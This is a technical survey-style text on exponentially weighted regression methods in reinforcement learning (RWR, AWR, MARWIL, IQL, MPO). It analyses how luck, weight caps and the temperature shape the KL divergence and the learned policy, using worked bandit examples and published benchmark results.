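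Large losses do little to reduce how often the fitted policy chooses the risky arm. Suppose that a loss on that arm gives a reward of −100 instead of 0. The weight of a loss falls from 1 to almost zero, and the arm's average weight falls from 3.67 to 3.00, the same as the safe arm's. The policy still chooses the risky arm half the time, although that arm's mean reward is now −66. *VIREL* (2018) similarly argues that methods that treat rewards as unnormalised probabilities, as Peters and Schaal's derivation does, can reduce the influence of large negative rewards and so encourage risk-seeking policies.

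Repeated rounds can correct the error or compound it, depending on the temperature. At β = 0.91, each round multiplies the odds of the risky arm by 11/9, so the policy approaches always gambling, which is the worst policy available. At β = 2, each round reduces those odds by about 5%, so the policy slowly approaches always choosing the safe arm. Two rounds at β = 2 with fresh outcomes end with 48% use of the risky arm, while a single round at β = 1 gives 54%. The rule that inverse temperatures add across rounds still holds if the reward is c(a), but c(a) depends on each round's temperature.

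### Nats spent on luck

Reweighting changes how often the data contain each action and also how often each action turns out well. A policy can copy only the change in actions. The chain rule for KL divergence separates the two:

KL(reweighted data || original data) = KL(π || π0) + Σ π(a) × KL(reweighted outcomes of a || true outcomes of a).

In the bandit at β = 0.91, the shares of the data are as follows:

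| Demonstration | Original share | Reweighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe arm, pays 1 | 50% | 45% |
| Risky arm, pays 2 | 16.7% | 45% |
| Risky arm, pays 0 | 33.3% | 10% |

The KL divergence of the reweighted data from the original data is 0.279 nats. Only 0.005 nats of this comes from the change in policy, which raises use of the risky arm from 50% to 55%. The other 0.274 nats, about 98% of the total, come from selecting lucky outcomes, which raises the risky arm's success rate from its true value of 33% to 82% in the reweighted data.

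The mean reward in the reweighted data is 1.35, and substituting this into the identity between divergence and reward gives the same 0.279 nats. But the policy trained on these data earns 0.817. A developer who calculates the divergence from the weights alone, as some practical estimators do, can therefore greatly overestimate both how far the policy moved and how much it will earn.

| Temperature β | Use of risky arm | Mean reward | KL from weights (nats) | KL of policy (nats) |
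|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.6% | 0.838 | 0.015 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 48.8% | 0.837 | 0.060 | 0.0003 |
| 0.91 | 55.0% | 0.817 | 0.279 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 0.760 | 0.761 | 0.099 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.667 | 1.79 | 0.69 |

Luck can increase the divergence calculated from the weights without biasing the policy. If every action's return includes Gaussian noise with the same distribution, every c(a) rises by the same amount and the policy is unaffected, but noise with a standard deviation of 2β adds 2 nats to the divergence. Weights proportional to the return, which Štrupl and colleagues use in their convergence proof, also avoid the bias, because the average weight for each action is proportional to its expected return. In the bandit, these weights lower the probability of choosing the risky arm to 40%. The reweighted data still diverge from the original data by 0.46 nats, of which the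 change in policy accounts for 0.02.

Filtering is also vulnerable to luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, study methods that learn which actions preceded each return and then imitate those that preceded a high one. In their example, the demonstrators choose among three actions with equal probability. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another is a gamble with a mean reward of −2.5, but it produces a third of the demonstrations with a return of 1. A learner that imitates those demonstrations has a mean reward of −0.17, however much data it has. Paster and colleagues prove that such a learner can reliably achieve a target only if selecting for the target leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged, which means that the luck term in the chain rule is zero.

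They also point out that common benchmarks hide the problem. Simulated locomotion and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so, and in a deterministic environment a sequence of actions that worked once will work again.

### Whole trajectories

When the weights apply to whole trajectories, luck can affect the reward at every step. The divergence then has three parts, from starting states, actions and transitions between states, and the policy controls only the actions. If each trajectory consists of ten independent plays of the bandit, weighted by total reward at β = 0.91, the divergence of the reweighted data from the original is 2.79 nats, of which the policy's ten choices account for 0.05.

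Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the effect on decisions made in sequence. Let V(s′) be the value the method assigns to the next state s′. At temperature β, the value of taking action a in state s is then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)],

where the average is over the states that might follow. This is the certainty equivalent again, with the next state as the gamble. One very good possible next state can dominate the average, even if the others are likely and terrible. Levine explains that the calculation treats the agent as if it could influence the environment's chance events, at a price for departing from their true probabilities. Such an agent would arrange for its risky actions to turn out well. A real agent cannot do this, and Levine warns that the resulting policies can have disastrous outcomes.

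When trajectories are weighted, the divergence calculated from the weights can also be too small. Suppose 90% of episodes start in an easy state that always pays 10. The rest start in a hard state, where one action pays 1 and the others pay nothing, and the demonstrators choose the paying action 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the easy episodes, so the weighted data diverges from the original by only 0.11 nats. But a flexible policy also learns to take the paying action in the hard state more than 99% of the time. Its divergence from the demonstrators is 4.56 nats in that state, or 0.46 nats averaged over episodes at their original frequencies.

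*Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) adjusts for lucky starts by subtracting the estimated average return for the starting state before exponentiating. Luck after the start still affects the weights. *HarnessMDP* (2026) uses recorded runs to train a controller for the software around a language model agent. Its theorems describe the reweighted trajectories, not the deployed controller, which it evaluates by experiment.

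### Exponentiating the expected return

The remedy is to average first and exponentiate afterwards. Levine does this by requiring the transition probabilities to stay at their true values, which replaces the formula for Q with

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)].

In the bandit at β = 0.91, the safe arm keeps its weight of 3, and every play of the risky arm gets a weight of 3^(2/3), or 2.08, whether it won or lost. The fitted policy takes the risky arm 41% of the time and earns 0.864 on average. Its divergence from the base policy is 0.016 nats. Calculating the divergence from the weights gives the same figure because the weights don't favor lucky plays.

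Subtracting the average return for the state, as Peng and colleagues do in advantage-weighted regression, does not have this effect if the exponent still contains a single observed return. With only one state, the subtraction divides every weight by the same number.

If each weight uses the mean of n independent returns, the effective reward is the certainty equivalent at temperature nβ, while the selection among actions stays at temperature β. The bonus for variance therefore shrinks by a factor of about n. Averaging two returns is enough to reverse the preference in the bandit, because the risky arm's average weight becomes (5/3)² ≈ 2.78, below the safe arm's 3.

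Few datasets contain repeated attempts from the same state, so most methods train a network to predict the expected return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) fits two functions. V(s) estimates an upper expectile of the values of the recorded actions, which lies between their mean and their maximum. Q(s,a) predicts the immediate reward plus the discounted V of the next state, and fitting it by squared error averages over the possible next states. Without this averaging, an upper expectile of the observed outcomes might be high because of a "lucky" transition instead of a good action. The final policy imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp((Q − V)/β).

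Paster and colleagues average differently. They train a network to group trajectories so that knowing a trajectory's group does not help predict chance events, then replace each trajectory's return with its group's average. On a scale where 1 is the best possible expected return, this raised performance from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling example, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a randomised opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

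### When the estimate is wrong

Using an estimate of expected return replaces luck with prediction error, which more demonstrations of an action may not reduce. If the network values the risky arm at 1.5 instead of 0.67, every play of that arm gets a weight of 5.2, including the losses. The policy then takes the risky arm 63% of the time and earns 0.789, less than with raw returns. All 0.036 nats of the divergence are now a real change in the policy, but in the wrong direction. In this example, using the estimate does better than using raw returns as long as the network overestimates the risky arm by less than 0.52.

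Overestimation is a particular danger because exponential weighting favours actions whose estimated values are too high. Kostrikov and colleagues reduce it by never evaluating the Q-network on actions missing from the data, and by training two Q-networks and using the lower estimate.

If every state in the data occurs only once, a sufficiently flexible Q-network can also memorise each observed return, luck included. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) proves that the policy has a similar weakness, because with one recorded action per state it learns to copy that action whatever its weight. The paper's method uses a learned Q to score several possible actions in each state. The test is a game in which the player has five moves to switch bits from 0 to 1. Advantage-weighted regression began to deteriorate at 8 bits, while the paper's method still did well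 at 30. The game's moves have no random outcomes, so this tests how well the learned values generalise to new states, but not how well they average out luck.

Missing information is another source of error. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train robots to search for objects using a limited view, such as a wrist camera, in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*. They prove that a value network restricted to the same view gives the wrong solution, and that standard temporal-difference learning does not recover even the values that network is meant to learn. They instead give the value network extra sensors during training, which the robot does not have afterwards. This approach outperformed the alternatives they tested in eight manipulation tasks.

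However, the extra sensors bring back part of the original problem. The policy does not observe the object's location, so its weight for an action is the average of exp(advantage/β) over the possible locations. The hidden location therefore acts as luck, and an action that works very well for one location and badly for the others gets the same kind of bonus as the risky arm.

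## Advantage-weighted regression

A return depends on the situation as well as the action. When the demonstrations cover many states, weighting by exp(return/β) therefore gives the most weight to whatever people did in favourable states. Suppose that demonstrators drive a delivery robot in an easy district half the time and in a hard district the other half. In both, they turn left or right with equal probability:

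| District | Return for left | Return for right | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Hard | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At β = 1, the worse action in the easy district has a weight of about 22,000, while the better action in the hard district has a weight of 7.4. This does no harm if the policy is conditioned on the district, because it then learns the tilted policy for each one, turning left 73% of the time in the easy district and right 88% of the time in the hard one. But a policy that isn't conditioned on the district has to use one probability for both, and the easy district's larger weights determine it. That policy turns left 73% of the time everywhere, and its average return is 5.63, lower than the demonstrators' 5.75.

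Advantage-weighted regression replaces the return in the exponent with the advantage, which is an action's expected return minus the average return for that state under the base policy. Here, turning left has an advantage of 0.5 in the easy district and −1 in the hard one, and turning right has the opposite values. With these weights, the same restricted policy turns left only 38% of the time, and its average return rises to 5.81.

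### Fitting a value function, then a policy

Wang and colleagues published the method in 2018 as MARWIL, short for monotonic advantage re-weighted imitation learning. Peng and colleagues published a version called AWR the next year. Both follow the same steps:

1. For each recorded step, add up the discounted rewards that followed it. This is the return, R.
2. Fit a value function V(s), usually a neural network, by minimising the squared error between V(s) and R. The best fit is the average return from state s.
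3. Subtract to get an estimated advantage, R − V(s).
4. Fit the policy by maximising the sum of exp((R − V(s))/β) × log π(a|s) over the recorded steps.

MARWIL learns from a fixed set of recordings and does not require the demonstrators' action probabilities. Because of the rescaling described earlier, a temperature of 1 corresponds to an advantage of typical size.

AWR usually collects its own data. In each round, it runs the latest policy for about 2,000 steps and adds them to a buffer of the most recent 50,000. It then updates the value function with 200 gradient steps and the policy with 1,000. The base policy is therefore a mixture of the policies from roughly the last 25 rounds. AWR also replaces the plain return with a TD(λ) estimate, which blends the observed rewards with the value function's predictions for later states.

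Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact advantages, the tilted policy is at least as good as the base policy from every starting state. The average advantage under the base policy is zero in each state, and tilting cannot lower it. By a standard theorem, a policy whose average advantage is never negative does at least as well as the base policy. The same holds for any weight that increases with the advantage, which is where the word "monotonic" comes from.

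The MARWIL paper reports tests on a simplified football game without a goalkeeper. A perfect player chose between 10% and 50% of the recorded actions, and a random player chose the rest. Averaged over three runs, MARWIL won more often than plain imitation and two policy-gradient methods at every mixture. The paper also reports that MARWIL, trained on millions of human recordings of the mobile battle game King of Glory, reached the level of an experienced player in one-on-one matches.

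### The missing partition function

Subtracting V(s) does not change the tilted policy, because it shifts every return in that state by the same amount. But it does change the state's total weight in the regression, which is proportional to d(s) × Z(s), where d(s) is the share of the data that comes from that state (see the section on reward-weighted regression). With returns in the exponent, Z(s) includes the factor exp(V(s)/β), which is why the easy district dominated. Using advantages removes that factor but leaves the rest of Z(s).

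Dividing each weight by its state's Z(s) would restore each state's original share of the data, and weighting by returns or by advantages would then give the same regression. In exact arithmetic, the baseline matters only because both methods omit this division.

Wang and colleagues explicitly describe their loss as a KL divergence from the tilted policy, averaged over a state distribution proportional to d(s) × Z(s). Peng and colleagues instead attribute the baseline to their choice of objective, the expected improvement over the base policy. Their derivation includes 1/Z(s) in one line and omits it from the next without comment. Furuta, Kozuno and colleagues, in *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describe AWR as setting Z(s) to 1.

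What remains of Z(s) has a neat interpretation. Exact advantages average zero under the base policy, so the formula for the reverse divergence reduces to

log Z(s) = KL(π0 || πβ) in state s.

Each state's weight is therefore multiplied by the exponential of its reverse divergence, so the states where the temperature makes selection strongest count most. In the delivery example, Z is 1.13 in the easy district and 1.54 in the hard one. Dividing by Z would make the restricted policy turn left 43% of the time, for an average return of 5.79. Without that division, the average return is 5.81, slightly better because the choice of direction matters more in the hard district.

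The extra weight can also be very large. Suppose that in one state the demonstrators take an action with an advantage of 10 in 1% of cases, and their other actions are all equally good. At β = 1, that state has a Z of about 221, so it counts as much as 221 equally common states in which every action is equally good. Random variation has a similar effect when the exponent contains an observed return. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2β multiplies a state's average weight by exp(2), or about 7.4, even if the noise is independent of the action.

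*Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defends omitting Z(s). It argues that Z(s) affects only the relative weight of different states, that no particular weighting is the correct one, and that Z(s) is hard to estimate and including it would make training less stable. This is right for a flexible policy with plenty of data in each state, but the omission matters when the network is too small to fit every state well, when training stops early, or when a few very large weights dominate each batch.

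### AWR's results in 2019

Peng and colleagues tested AWR on standard simulated control tasks, mostly teaching two-legged, four-legged and humanoid bodies to move. The table shows average final returns over five training runs. Soft actor-critic (SAC) directly adjusts the policy to increase the sum of a learned estimate of return and a bonus for randomness.

| Task | RWR | AWR | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
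| Ant | 181 | 5,067 | 5,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 9,136 | 9,297 |
| Hopper | 605 | 3,405 | 2,769 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 4,996 | 8,048 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 5,813 | 5,805 |
| LunarLander | 185 | 229 | – |

AWR did far better than reward-weighted regression on every task except LunarLander, where the gap was small. SAC scored well above AWR on Humanoid, the hardest task, and somewhat above it on Ant. SAC also needed less data to reach a given score.

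AWR subtracts a baseline, but it also reuses old data and estimates returns differently from RWR, so the performance gap between the two can't be attributed to the baseline alone. In ablations, which remove one component at a time, Peng and colleagues found that the baseline and the replay buffer mattered most. Training on only the latest policy's data made learning unstable, possibly because the network overfitted a small batch. Replacing TD(λ) with plain returns hurt performance less.

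The experiments also used buffers ranging from 5,000 to 500,000 steps. Small buffers could make training unstable. Large buffers made it steadier but sometimes slower, because old data stays in them longer. The base policy therefore changes more slowly, and each new policy must remain close to it.

AWR also learned acrobatic movements for simulated characters from motion-capture recordings. On a scale from 0 to 1, its humanoid scored 0.78 on a cartwheel, compared with 0.03 for RWR and 0.76 for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. On a dog's trot, all three scored 0.86.

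The tests on static datasets are the closest to ordinary imitation. For each task, AWR learned from a million steps, with rewards, generated by a policy trained with SAC, and collected no new data. It matched or beat the policies that generated the data, and performed about as well as BCQ and BEAR, two more complicated methods designed for this setting. Plain imitation often beat standard reinforcement learning algorithms on these datasets, because those algorithms can assign high values to actions that don't appear in the data.

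Furuta and colleagues later compared the algorithms in a common codebase, with ten runs each. AWR again did well on Hopper and Humanoid, but it scored 1,127 on Ant, compared with 5,532 for SAC. In a separate test with the original settings, they reproduced AWR's published results, so the lower score reflects different settings rather than a failed replication. AWR was also sensitive to network size. With a larger network, its Ant score fell to 35 and its Humanoid score from 5,573 to 665.

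### A temperature of 0.05 and a cap of 20

Peng and colleagues used β = 0.05 in every experiment and capped each weight at 20, because very large weights can make gradients explode. They mention the cap only as an implementation detail, but it has a large effect at this temperature.

A weight reaches 20 when the advantage equals β log 20, which is 0.15. Any action with a larger advantage gets the same weight, while an advantage of −0.15 gives a weight of 0.05. If advantages are usually much larger than 0.15 in magnitude, almost every recorded action has a weight of either 20 or nearly zero, and the method becomes a hard filter that imitates the actions with above-average returns and ignores the rest.

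The four-action case shows how this changes the effect of the temperature. The average reward is 0.72, so B, C and D have positive advantages and A has a negative one. The next table compares the exact tilted policy with the policy the same regression learns with weights capped at 20.

| Temperature β | Share of D, no cap | KL, no cap (nats) | Share of D, cap of 20 | KL, cap of 20 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
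| 4 | 2.2% | 0.025 | 2.2% | 0.025 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.595 | 13% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.87 | 6.1% | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 99% | 4.55 | 4.0% | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 4.61 | 2.2% | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 4.61 | 2.0% | 0.69 |

Lowering the temperature always increases selection without the cap, but with the cap, selection first rises and then falls. D reaches the cap first, followed by C and then B at lower temperatures. In the low-temperature limit, the learner imitates B, C and D in the demonstrators' own proportions. The KL divergence is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the filter keeps half of the demonstrations.

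The cap also makes the baseline matter within a single state. At β = 1, capping exp(reward/β) at 20 without subtracting the average would cut D's share to 7% instead of 13%. At β = 0.05, on a task where almost every return is above 0.15, almost every weight would be 20, and the method would become plain imitation of its buffer. If the ablation without a baseline kept the same cap and temperature, this could partly explain why it did badly.

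How close AWR came to a hard filter depends on the size of its advantages, and so on whether the code rescaled them before exponentiating. The paper's formulas don't include rescaling, but d3rlpy, an open-source library with its own implementation of AWR, subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation. The version that does this has a default temperature of 1 and caps the weights at 20. An earlier release had a default temperature of 0.05.

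Suppose the advantages are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 1, the cap affects only advantages more than three standard deviations above the mean, and it lowers the divergence from 0.50 to 0.48 nats. At β = 0.05, 44% of the actions reach the cap, and the divergence is 0.73 nats rather than the 200 given by the uncapped formula σ²/(2β²). The published temperature therefore does not imply that AWR applied hundreds of nats per decision.

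The exponent in AWR contains one recorded return, which depends partly on luck, although the derivation uses an expected return averaged over the policies in the buffer. Estimating that average properly would require restarting several policies from the same state. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that using a single return biases the exponentiated advantage, but say that it worked well in practice.

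The cap reverses this bias. In the two-armed bandit from the previous section, the average return is 0.83. At β = 0.05, plays of the safe arm and wins on the risky arm both reach the cap, while losses get almost no weight. The average weight is 20 for the safe arm and 6.7 for the risky one, so the policy takes the risky arm 25% of the time, whereas without the cap it would take it nearly always. At low temperatures, a capped learner favours actions that often beat the state's average, largely regardless of the margin. An action that usually does slightly better than average but occasionally ends in disaster therefore gets almost as much weight on average as one that always does slightly better.

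### Nats per step and nats per episode

The divergences above apply to a single decision, but a policy makes many decisions in an episode. Starting states and transitions follow the same rules under both policies, so only the actions contribute to the divergence between episodes, and the chain rule gives

KL(episodes under π || episodes under π0) = Σ E[ KL(π(·|s_t) || π0(·|s_t)) ],

where the sum runs over the steps t and each average is over the states that the new policy reaches.

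A divergence of 0.1 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over a 100-step episode. In a choice between left and right, raising the probability of going right from 50% to 72% takes about 0.1 nats and would be hard to notice in any one decision. But over 100 independent choices, the new policy goes right about 72 times, and the base policy goes right at least that often in only about six episodes per million. A policy that exactly reproduced a filter keeping half of the actions at each step would accumulate 69 nats over 100 steps.

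Weighting individual steps can produce much stronger selection than weighting whole episodes. With a thousand recorded episodes, reweighting whole episodes can produce a KL divergence from the original data of at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Weighting individual steps can exceed this limit by combining good decisions from different episodes, so the trained policy may behave in a way that no demonstrator did from start to finish.

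The constraint in AWR's derivation limits the average divergence per state in the data. If the new policy spends more time in states where it differs strongly from the demonstrators, its total divergence over an episode will be higher than that average multiplied by the number of steps. The derivation also estimates the new policy's improvement using states from the data, which is accurate only while the two policies remain close.

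### Variants with a learned critic

Several later methods keep the weighted regression but estimate the advantage with a critic, a network Q(s,a) that predicts the return from a given action. Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) has the same tilted policy as its target and trains Q using the immediate reward and the critic's own prediction for the next state. One version of critic-regularised regression (CRR) replaces the exponential with a weight of one for actions whose estimated advantage is positive and zero for the others. AWR approaches this rule when its advantages are large compared with the temperature and most weights reach the cap. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), described in the previous section, is another of these critic-based methods.

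In the comparison by Furuta and colleagues, neither AWAC nor AWR was consistently better. AWAC scored 3,659 on Ant, compared with AWR's 1,127, but AWR scored higher on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid.

### Recent uses in robotics and language models

A critic can also supply the missing partition function. *FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) trains simulated robots by drawing several candidate actions in each state from the policy that collected the data. The critic scores the candidates, and the method normalises their exponential weights to sum to one within the state. Every state then has the same total weight, and subtracting a baseline from the scores does not change the weights. The full target includes a bonus for randomness; without it, the target is the tilted policy.

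On two robotics benchmarks, FERPO performed competitively with existing methods, and its policy updates were faster than those of REPPO, a recent method that follows the critic's gradient. FERPO is less suited to imitation from a fixed dataset, where the critic would have to estimate the value of actions that don't appear in the data.

*Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also divides by the normaliser. It concerns diffusion models, which generate an output by gradually removing noise. The paper shows that subtracting any constant from the normalised weight leaves the expected update unchanged, provided that the regression measures each sample against the old model's prediction. Subtracting 1 makes the weights average zero, so training pushes the model away from samples with below-average weights. In AWR, every weight is positive, so the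 learner imitates even bad actions to some extent.

For language models, *Beyond Normalization* (2026) learns a separate partition function for each question. The method applies where a program can check the answer, as with mathematics problems. It trains the model and an estimate of log Z together by minimising the squared difference between the two sides of

log Z + log( new(answer)/old(answer) ) = reward/β,

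averaged over answers from the old model. For a given new model, the best estimate is

log Z = (mean reward)/β + KL(old || new).

The divergence is zero before training starts, so the estimate is the mean reward divided by β, which is AWR's baseline V(s) in units of the temperature. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is the model's success rate, so the learned log Z also indicates how hard each question is. The paper proposes using it to schedule training by difficulty.

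### Poor demonstrations

Exponential weights never reach zero, so bad demonstrations always have some influence. *CAWR* (Hu, 2025) studies how much harm this does when a dataset contains many poor actions. Part of the problem is the target itself, because if the demonstrators almost never took the best action, the tilted policy at a moderate temperature will rarely take it either.

The other part comes from fitting the policy. Many robot policies are Gaussians with a fixed width, for which weighted maximum likelihood amounts to minimising a weighted squared error. Squared error is very sensitive to distant points. Suppose that 80% of drivers steer at 0, with an advantage of 0.25, and 20% steer at 5, with an advantage of −1. Plain imitation gives a mean steering angle of 1. At β = 1, the drivers who steer at 5 still have 6.7% of the total weight, so the mean is 0.33. At β = 0.5, the mean is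 0.10. Minimising the absolute error instead would give the weighted median, which is 0 at both temperatures.

Hu proves that, for such Gaussian policies, the possible error grows with the share of poor actions and their distance from the good ones. CAWR therefore replaces the squared error with losses that grow more slowly, such as the absolute error. It also more often selects training examples with high estimated advantages.

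The second change strengthens selection. In one version, examples are sampled with priority exp(advantage/β), and the loss is then weighted by the same exponential, up to a cap. CAWR omits the usual correction for uneven sampling. If sampling is proportional to priority and no weight reaches the cap, the result is a tilt at β/2. When selection is weak, this tilt has about four times the KL divergence of a tilt at β. Some of CAWR's improvement may therefore come from a lower effective temperature.

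The experiments suggest that the resampling did most of the work. Hu used standard datasets for three simulated walking robots, scoring a random policy near 0 and an expert near 100:

| Dataset | Plain imitation | Absolute error only | Absolute error and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 61.8 | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert mixed | 62.0 | 59.1 | 93.3 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 94.2 | 95.3 | 90.9 |

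On the mixed HalfCheetah data, resampling with the ordinary squared error scored 92.6, nearly as much as the combination. The published score for IQL on those data was 86.7, but Hu's reproduction reached only 62.6. The improvement over the best earlier result is therefore smaller than it appears in the table. Each score is the highest that the method reached during training, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates. On the expert HalfCheetah data, where most demonstrations were good, the full method did slightly worse than plain imitation.

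## Choosing a temperature and checking the selection applied

The same temperature can produce a KL divergence of a fraction of a nat on one dataset and several nats on another. A developer can avoid this by deciding how many nats to allow and then solving for the temperature.

### Solving for β

Let the budget be ε nats. As shown earlier, every policy π satisfies R(π) ≤ β KL(π || π0) + β log Z, whatever the temperature. If π stays within the budget, its KL term is at most βε, so

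R(π) ≤ g(β), where g(β) = βε + β log Z.

The function g is called the dual of the budget problem. Each β gives an upper limit on the reward that the budget allows, and the lowest of these limits is the most informative. As β rises, log Z changes at the rate −R(πβ)/β², so the slope of g is

dg/dβ = ε + log Z − R(πβ)/β = ε − KL(πβ || π0),

where the last step uses the identity between divergence and reward. The slope is zero exactly where the tilted policy's divergence equals the budget. Because the divergence falls as β rises, g decreases up to that temperature and increases beyond it. At the minimum, g equals R(πβ), so the tilted policy reaches the limit.

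With a budget of 1 nat, the four-action case gives these values:

| Temperature β | g(β) | KL (nats) | Slope of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.812 | 2.14 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.38 | 2.87 | −1.87 |
| 0.25 | 3.10 | 4.55 | −3.55 |

The solution is β ≈ 0.812, where the expected reward is 2.14 and the policy takes the shortcut D 27% of the time. Multiplying every reward by 10 would raise the solution to 8.12 and leave the policy unchanged. With a budget above the 4.61-nat ceiling, the slope of g is positive at every temperature, so g approaches its lowest value as β approaches zero.

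A real training run estimates Z from recorded rewards, so the temperature that meets a given KL budget depends on which rewards the data contain. A sample of ten demonstrations has a 90% chance of containing no D. If it consists of five As, three Bs and two Cs, a budget of 1 nat gives β ≈ 0.46. On a larger dataset with the usual share of Ds, the same temperature would give a KL divergence of 3.2 nats.

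### Methods that adjust β to a budget

Peters, Mülling and Altun introduced relative entropy policy search (REPS) in 2010. In each round, it finds β by minimising a dual of this kind, then reweights the data. Its budget, as Wang and colleagues describe it, applies to the joint distribution of states and actions, so Z is a single average over all the recorded pairs. With a joint budget, the reweighting can make favourable states more common even when no policy could do so. REPS therefore also requires the reweighted states to be consistent with how the system moves from one state to the next. This condition puts a value function into the exponent, and the algorithm fits that function and β together.

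Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), which Abdolmaleki and colleagues published in 2018, derives its exponential weights from an EM argument like the one behind reward-weighted regression. Its budget limits the divergence between action distributions, averaged over states. The dual then contains the average of log Z(s) over states instead of the logarithm of one overall average:

g(β) = βε + β E[log Z(s)].

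In the delivery example, β = 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.11 nats in the easy district and 0.33 in the hard one, so an average budget of 0.22 nats corresponds to β = 1. Weighting the data by exponentiated advantages at this temperature changes the joint distribution slightly more, by 0.25 nats, because it also makes the hard district more common.

The slope of the dual also shows how to adjust β during training, raising it when the measured divergence exceeds the budget and lowering it when the divergence falls short. Dong and colleagues use this type of rule. With a learned critic, a fixed low temperature magnifies the critic's errors, while a high one gains little even when the critic is accurate. On a simulated task of moving a can, two methods with fixed temperatures became unstable despite clipped gradients, and their success rate fell from over 80% to near zero, while the adaptive method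 remained stable.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) uses a KL budget because the scale of the reward is unknown. The method learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, without assuming how a difference in reward translates into a probability of being chosen. Rewards twice as large could then fit the same choices equally well, so a fixed β would be meaningless, but a budget in nats still determines the policy.

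After training, Kallus calculates the average divergence on a set of held-out prompts and searches for the β at which it matches the budget. This step needs only the prompts, with no new answers or preference labels. The error it adds to the policy shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of prompts, so using four times as many prompts roughly halves it. The bound on this error is weaker when the learned scores vary little between answers, because the divergence then changes little with β.

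A single network may not be able to represent the calibrated policy. For language models, Kallus approximates it by mixing the next-token scores of the original and trained models. This ignores how each token affects the probability of what can follow, so the approximation is good only if the two models remain close. A developer who samples this way should measure the divergence again.

### Fixed and scaled temperatures

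Adjusting β takes extra work, and Peng and colleagues found that a constant β was also effective in AWR. But how strongly a constant β selects depends on the size of the advantages, which differs between tasks and can change during training.

Wang and colleagues divide the advantages by a running estimate c, which adapts slowly. Each update moves c² by one hundred-millionth of the difference between the latest squared advantage and the current c². With one update per recorded step, c² would take about 70 million steps to move halfway from its starting value to the average squared advantage. That is a small fraction of their King of Glory recordings, which contain tens of billions of steps. In a small experiment, however, the starting value may largely determine c, and therefore the real temperature.

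*AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with a frozen robot policy that turns random noise into movements, and trains a small network to adjust the noise. The training gives more weight to demonstrated movements with higher estimated advantages. It rescales the advantages within each batch of 256 so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then weights each movement by the exponential of three times its rescaled advantage. In the original units, the temperature is therefore one third of the range of advantages in the batch.

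If the temperature is set to one third of the range of advantages in the batch, no weight can be more than about 20 times another. The KL divergence of the weighted batch from the unweighted one is therefore at most about 1.01 nats. For 256 Gaussian advantages, the range is typically about 5.6 standard deviations, so the temperature is about 1.9 standard deviations and the divergence is only about 0.14 nats. A single extreme advantage widens the range, which raises the temperature and weakens selection among the other 255.

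When all the actions are about equally good, scaling the temperature to the spread of the data enlarges the small differences between them, which may be mostly noise, until they count as much as large differences would elsewhere. *Learning When to Refine* (Tong, 2026) limits this effect with a minimum temperature when training a controller to choose how many corrections to apply at each step of a learned physics simulation. The temperature is the standard deviation of the available actions' advantages or a preset minimum, whichever is larger, so differences well below the minimum have little effect on the exponential weights.

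### Temperature sweeps

Many developers try several temperatures and keep the one that scores best. Wang and colleagues did this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their data came from ten races driven by a good rule-based controller and ten driven at random. The policy mapped the raw screen image to a steering angle. They compared exponential weights with the linear weights 1 + advantage/β, the first two terms of the exponential's series. Linear weights can be negative, in which case training pushes the policy away from the action.

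| Temperature β | Linear weights | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plain imitation) | 2,710 | 2,710 |
| 4 | 6,396 | 5,583 |
| 2 | 6,735 | 6,832 |
| 1.33 | 6,758 | 7,670 |
| 1 | 7,152 | 9,492 |

Exponential weighting did worse than linear weighting at the mildest setting and much better at the strongest. Its score was still rising when the sweep stopped, so the best temperature may be below 1. Strong selection was likely to help here because good driving was common in the data and easy to distinguish from a random driver's mistakes. In a state where the good and random drivers' actions are equally common, removing the random ones requires a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats.

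Tang and colleagues ran a sweep on four simulated tasks in which a robot hand operates objects such as a faucet and a laptop lid. Each success rate is an average over three training runs, and the paper reports an accuracy of about half a point. For the scaled advantages, β is a fraction of the batch's range.

| Temperature β | Success, scaled advantages | Success, raw advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 46.5% |
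| 0.33 | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.2 | 60.5% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 58.5% | 37.0% |

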